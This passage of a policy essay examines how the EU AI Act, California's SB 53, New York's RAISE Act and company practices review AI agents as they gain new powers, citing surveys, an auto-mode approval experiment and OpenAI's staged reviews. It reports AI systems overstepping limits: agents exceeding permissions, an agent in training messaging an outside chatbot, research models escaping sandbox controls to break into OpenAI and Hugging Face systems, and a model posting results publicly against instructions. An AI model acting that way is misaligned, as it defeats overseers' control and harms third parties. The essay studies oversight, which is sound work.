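The cut-off date gives providers a reason to release systems early, with their most ambitious functions already included. A provider that launches a recruitment program on 1 December 2027 can sell the same design to private employers indefinitely, while a competitor that launches two days later has to meet every high-risk requirement.

This advantage may not last long for software, though. A company must avoid significant changes to keep it, and customers soon abandon an assistant that doesn't improve. Some buyers will also insist on a product that meets the new rules. The exemption is more useful for equipment that stays the same for ten years.

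The rule can also discourage improvements. A provider that redesigns its program to treat applicants more fairly may lose the exemption, which it would have kept by leaving the bias alone.

Small updates can also add up to a large change, even though each may look insignificant. Suppose that each of eight updates causes one more in every 100 qualified applicants over 50 to miss the shortlist, so that together they cause eight more in every 100 to miss it. A comparison with the initial conformity assessment would reveal the total, but for a product from before the cut-off, the company may have only the previous version to compare with. The Act has no explicit equivalent of the railways' additionality criterion.

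Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. He doesn't want routine updates to require new assessments, and he warns that the check would raise companies' costs. The proposal is more notable because his paper appeared in a series supported by companies that would bear some of those costs, including Apple and Microsoft.

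There are good reasons to spare existing products. Hospitals and employers can't replace all their systems at once, and providers designed those systems under the rules of the time. The Omnibus also cites late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Without standards, a provider would have had to guess what evidence an assessor would accept.

These reasons justify a delay better than a permanent exemption. The EU's rules on automatic braking for pedestrians gave existing car models two extra years, after which every new car had to comply. Article 111 sets no such deadline for the private sector. An applicant rejected by a program in 2032 could therefore have less protection because the provider sold the first copy in 2027.

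The European Partnership for Democracy (2026) argues that the Act's classification of systems depends so much on their intended purpose that even software for targeting political advertisements at small groups hardly fits the high-risk definitions. If a system never counts as high-risk, neither the cut-off nor the test for substantial modification matters.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), these are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total, but connecting the model to an email account does not. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations crosses the threshold if the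 company later uses another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune it.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The state does not have to approve the release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each large developer therefore sets its own test for such changes, and outsiders can read it.

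The duty to publish a new report applies to a new or substantially modified model, so adding tools or permissions around an unchanged model would probably not require one. Lawmakers had broader wording available, since an older California law on disclosing training data applies to changes in an AI "system or service", according to the California Legislature's digest. A developer could argue that an assistant with new powers has new intended uses, which the law firm ZwillGen lists among the report's contents, but those contents don't determine when a new report is due.

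Regulators can't easily settle the matter by changing the law's definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the Attorney General adjust them, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If it treats modified versions as SB 53 does, giving an old model a new permission would probably not count as modifying it in New York either.

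A test based on the model makes sense for some catastrophic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, which depends heavily on the information the model contains. It works less well for agents, because a developer may have to publish a new report after extensively retraining a model to improve its Finnish, but probably not after letting an unchanged model delete customers' files.

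## What the earlier cases predict for agents, and the evidence so far

An agent often gains power because somebody connects an unchanged model to new tools, so agents could repeat much of the history of cars, trains and medical devices. That history suggests five predictions.

| Prediction | Case it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter as helpers and gain authority without a new review | Driver-assistance cameras, AI note-takers | Organisations reassess a tool before they let it act |
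| Reviews follow a product's declared category, not what it can do | Tesla's Level 2 systems, the FDA's product codes | New abilities trigger stricter checks |
| Human approval stays in the safety argument after people stop checking | Tesla's Autopilot | Companies measure the checking and change the argument |
| Published safety evidence trails capability | Car standards that followed learned braking by 12 years | Developers publish tests of each agent when they release it |
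| Harm is hard to attribute | The TruDi navigation system | Somebody records every version and action |

Copilot's history already fits several of these predictions, so other products are a better test. Most of the data come from companies that sell agents or protection against them, and both kinds of company have an interest in the result.

### How much authority agents gain, and who reviews it

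Some well-known agents did begin as helpers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. ChatGPT and Perplexity both came out in 2022 and gained the ability to act later. Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or gained major agentic functions in 2024 or 2025, though that figure doesn't separate new products from older ones that added these functions.

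Users also hand over more authority with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Some of this difference may arise because people who trusted the tool from the start were more likely to keep using it heavily. The study covered people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

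Most stretches of work remained short, with a median of 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so people's habits probably changed as well as the software.

Programmers switch off approvals without a meeting, but their organisations could still review agents at a higher level. Surveys give a mixed picture of whether they do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports on a survey of 445 IT and security staff in September and November 2025. Only 31 per cent said their organisation had formally adopted a policy on agents, and 54 per cent reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. In a survey by the login company Okta, 90 per cent of executives were confident they could see which AI tools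 their organisation used, but 52 per cent of employees admitted using some without approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance figures need some caution because Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 53 per cent said that agents had exceeded their permissions and 8 per cent said that this never happened. Zenity's chief executive called such violations routine for "9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never".

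Approvals can also stay in force after they are no longer needed. In research reported by SecurityBrief UK, organisations had ended, abandoned or indefinitely paused 31 per cent of their agent pilots. The access they had granted for those pilots may still be active.

Other surveys show that somebody often does have to approve agents. *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment* (Knowles, 2026) describes a survey of 3,700 decision-makers in 23 countries, 67 per cent of whom had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. People can only feel such pressure if their approval matters, so many of these organisations must have had a decision point, though perhaps a weak one. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but said that the wish to keep up with competitors and internal demand had outweighed them.

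Reviews sometimes slow the adoption of agents too. A report by the security company Apono suggests that security chiefs act as gatekeepers and add layers of review. In a Ponemon Institute survey, according to ASIS International, concerns about risk were delaying the use of agents, and only 38 per cent of respondents said their organisation had fully or partially adopted them.

There is therefore strong evidence that authority has grown, but not that it has grown without review. These figures mostly concern agents or AI in general, whereas the prediction is about tools that people approved before they could act. A better survey would start with assistants bought in 2023 and ask whether anyone reassessed them when they gained the ability to send messages.

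### Whether reviews follow the label or the ability

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and known incidents. They also rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only watches.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
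| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 and 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | Often levels 3 to 5 in use | 66% |

The agents that do the most on their own come with the least safety information, the opposite of what we would expect if reviews followed ability. This may be partly because several chat assistants come from the large AI developers, which publish the most. But the researchers also found that makers of enterprise agents mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, much like what Copilot's certificates cover.

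Buyers do something similar. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 43 per cent of respondents named HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, among the frameworks that most influenced how they govern agents, and 34 per cent named SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Whether HIPAA applies depends on the kind of data an organisation holds, not on whether a program reads the data or acts on them. However, 37 per cent named the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

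The clearest counterexample comes from a developer, OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because of this ability, whatever category of product Astra would be used in.

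However, the thresholds cover only severe dangers. A model doesn't get closer to Critical when an employer lets it delete files. The prediction therefore fails for abilities such as hacking at the developers that test for them, but it is much more accurate for the everyday powers of office software.

### Whether people still check what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that asking for approval keeps users safe but produces "approval fatigue", and people stop paying close attention.

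Later figures support this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That is weak evidence by itself, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, so they could be critical when there was something worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

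An experiment gives better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

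| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

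The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer who could lose their own database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But even if people at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

Anthropic has argued that experienced users watch Claude's work as a whole instead of approving each step, because they interrupt it in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. This is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). People who interrupt to get better code won't necessarily notice a dangerous command.

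The earlier cases suggested that human approval would stay in the safety argument even if the checking was poor, but Anthropic departed from that pattern. It measured how well people checked the agent's actions, found that they did it poorly, and made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. The change is close to a rewritten safety argument, backed by published evidence.

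It is also a large step for a learned component, because one trained program now approves most of what another does. Anthropic changed the default for individual customers, who could switch back, and promised to email administrators at large organisations before changing it for them. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other organisations still rely on human approval. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by The Paypers, 38 per cent of respondents required human approval when an agent exceeded its limits, and only 11 per cent blocked the action automatically. If the approvers check no better than the testers did, human approval is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

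### What developers publish about safety

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 per cent) across the 30 agents in the index. Nine developers' agents had capability benchmark results, but only four agents had their own system card (a published safety report): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents. The researchers found documented testing by outsiders for three.

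Safety reports on the underlying models fill part of the gap. But whether an agent deletes the wrong file also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so testing only the model gives incomplete evidence of the agent's safety, just as testing only the engine would for a car.

The researchers used only public documents and answers from the companies. An empty entry therefore means only that they found nothing, and the company may still have run tests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

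The index covers a single date, so it can't show how far safety evidence trails capability. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed the risks. The two editions cover agents selected in different ways, so comparing them doesn't measure a trend. Some developers have since published much more, including the auto mode experiment. The prediction holds for 2025, and a third edition would show whether it still does.

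### Tracing harm to an agent

With the TruDi system, outsiders couldn't tell which functions were running during an operation. The records for agents vary widely. In the index, ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve give users no way to monitor their usage, or only notify them when they reach their limit. The other party may not know that an agent was involved, since 21 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

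Developers also see only part of how agents are used. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It could see each action but could not reliably link separate requests into one task, and it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. On the customer side, Deloitte found that about 80 per cent of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide and audit trails of what it did.

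Tracing can work very well when one company controls the whole system. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and OpenAI later identified the faulty setting that had let the message out. No court has a comparable record of what happened in the two TruDi operations.

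An agent's mistake is hardest to explain when the model, the agent and the permissions come from different companies. If a landlord's AI agent sends the wrong rent demand, one company may have changed the model that week, another may have changed the agent's instructions, and the landlord's staff may have changed the spreadsheet. Each can have good records of its own part and still be unable to explain the mistake.

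### Where agents differ from cars and scanners

Agents are software, so a maker can often restore the previous version within hours. This favours small steps, because a mistake need not last long. But restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Easy reversal also makes each step look minor to whoever approves it, as the railway's reversibility criterion did for the camera in the cab.

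Software can be logged completely, whereas nobody can replay a surgeon's hand movements from memory. This counts against the prediction about attribution, at least in the long run, because the records are missing by choice and not because of a technical limit. But a log can also fail without the customer noticing, as Copilot's audit log fault showed.

Most uses of agents are not safety-critical. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and programmers can test code before anyone relies on it, so a light review is reasonable and rules as strict as those for trains would be excessive. But the comparison with the earlier cases gets stronger as the same agents move into medicine and finance, where a user may need as much expertise to check the work as to do it.

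Finally, nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Of the differences from the earlier cases, this one most clearly brings both benefits and risks. Assessors can concentrate on a few models, but a single update can improve or damage many products overnight, including some whose makers and customers changed nothing. Those makers may not know that the model has changed, whereas a carmaker knows when it has fitted a different camera.

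### The case for gradual release

In iterative deployment, a developer gives a system to a few users first and gradually widens access while learning how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process for a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it did things that earlier tests hadn't revealed. For example, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only in the company's internal chat.

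OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over several weeks.

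The strongest argument for gradual release is that no fixed set of tests can cover everything an agent might do over several days, so some failures will first appear in use. A developer can only influence whether they appear among a few closely watched employees or among millions of customers. Another six months of the same tests would have delayed the model without finding these failures, because the tests were designed for shorter tasks.

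By releasing the model gradually, OpenAI also learned that a single long task can creep to a result nobody would have approved, even when every action in it looks acceptable.

Critics can accept all this and still ask for stopping rules, which state before a release what result would halt it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of companies' policies. OpenAI's account of the long-running model, by contrast, doesn't give a failure rate that would have triggered the pause.

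A simple calculation shows why the rule has to come first. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks.

1. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no serious error is about 90 per cent.
2. If the developer then releases the agent for ten million tasks, it will make about 1,000 serious errors.
3. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a serious error.
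4. If an error appears after 20,000 tasks and the developer repairs the agent, the count should start again, because the repaired version has completed none.

Without a rule, it is tempting to run 10,000 more tasks and declare the trial complete.

Gradual release also protects outsiders only if the limits hold. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered, about two weeks before it published its account, that research models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models had broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to be part of a trial.

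OpenAI has been willing to pause training even when this was expensive. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI disclosed in August a two-week pause in part of its training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run. It paused again after the September incident, until 1 October. These decisions count against the idea that commercial pressure always keeps companies from stopping. But most of them followed a failure or a warning, and OpenAI chose how long each pause lasted.

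### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how a model starts in an isolated research environment and may then move to staff use and later to public release. Each move is a set decision point that requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

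The move to staff use is the more interesting one because customers and regulators don't normally see it. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then gains access to the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, even if the model itself hasn't changed, and tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. In the earlier cases, a change in a system's surroundings rarely prompted a review.

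Still, OpenAI judges its own models. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can supply valuable independent evidence, but that doesn't give them the power to refuse approval.

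It is also uncertain how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. A review also does not guarantee a quick reaction later. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job in the September incident, so most of the delay may come from deciding to give the order.

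The largest omission is after release, because the reviews apply when a model moves from one stage to the next, and a released model has no next stage. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out a related gap in 2025. The company's updated framework had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may well review major new functions by other means, but a model could pass its release review as a chatbot in January and gain access to customers' mailboxes in June without changing stage. Granting the new permission would have to trigger a review, and the person who grants it often works for one of OpenAI's customers.
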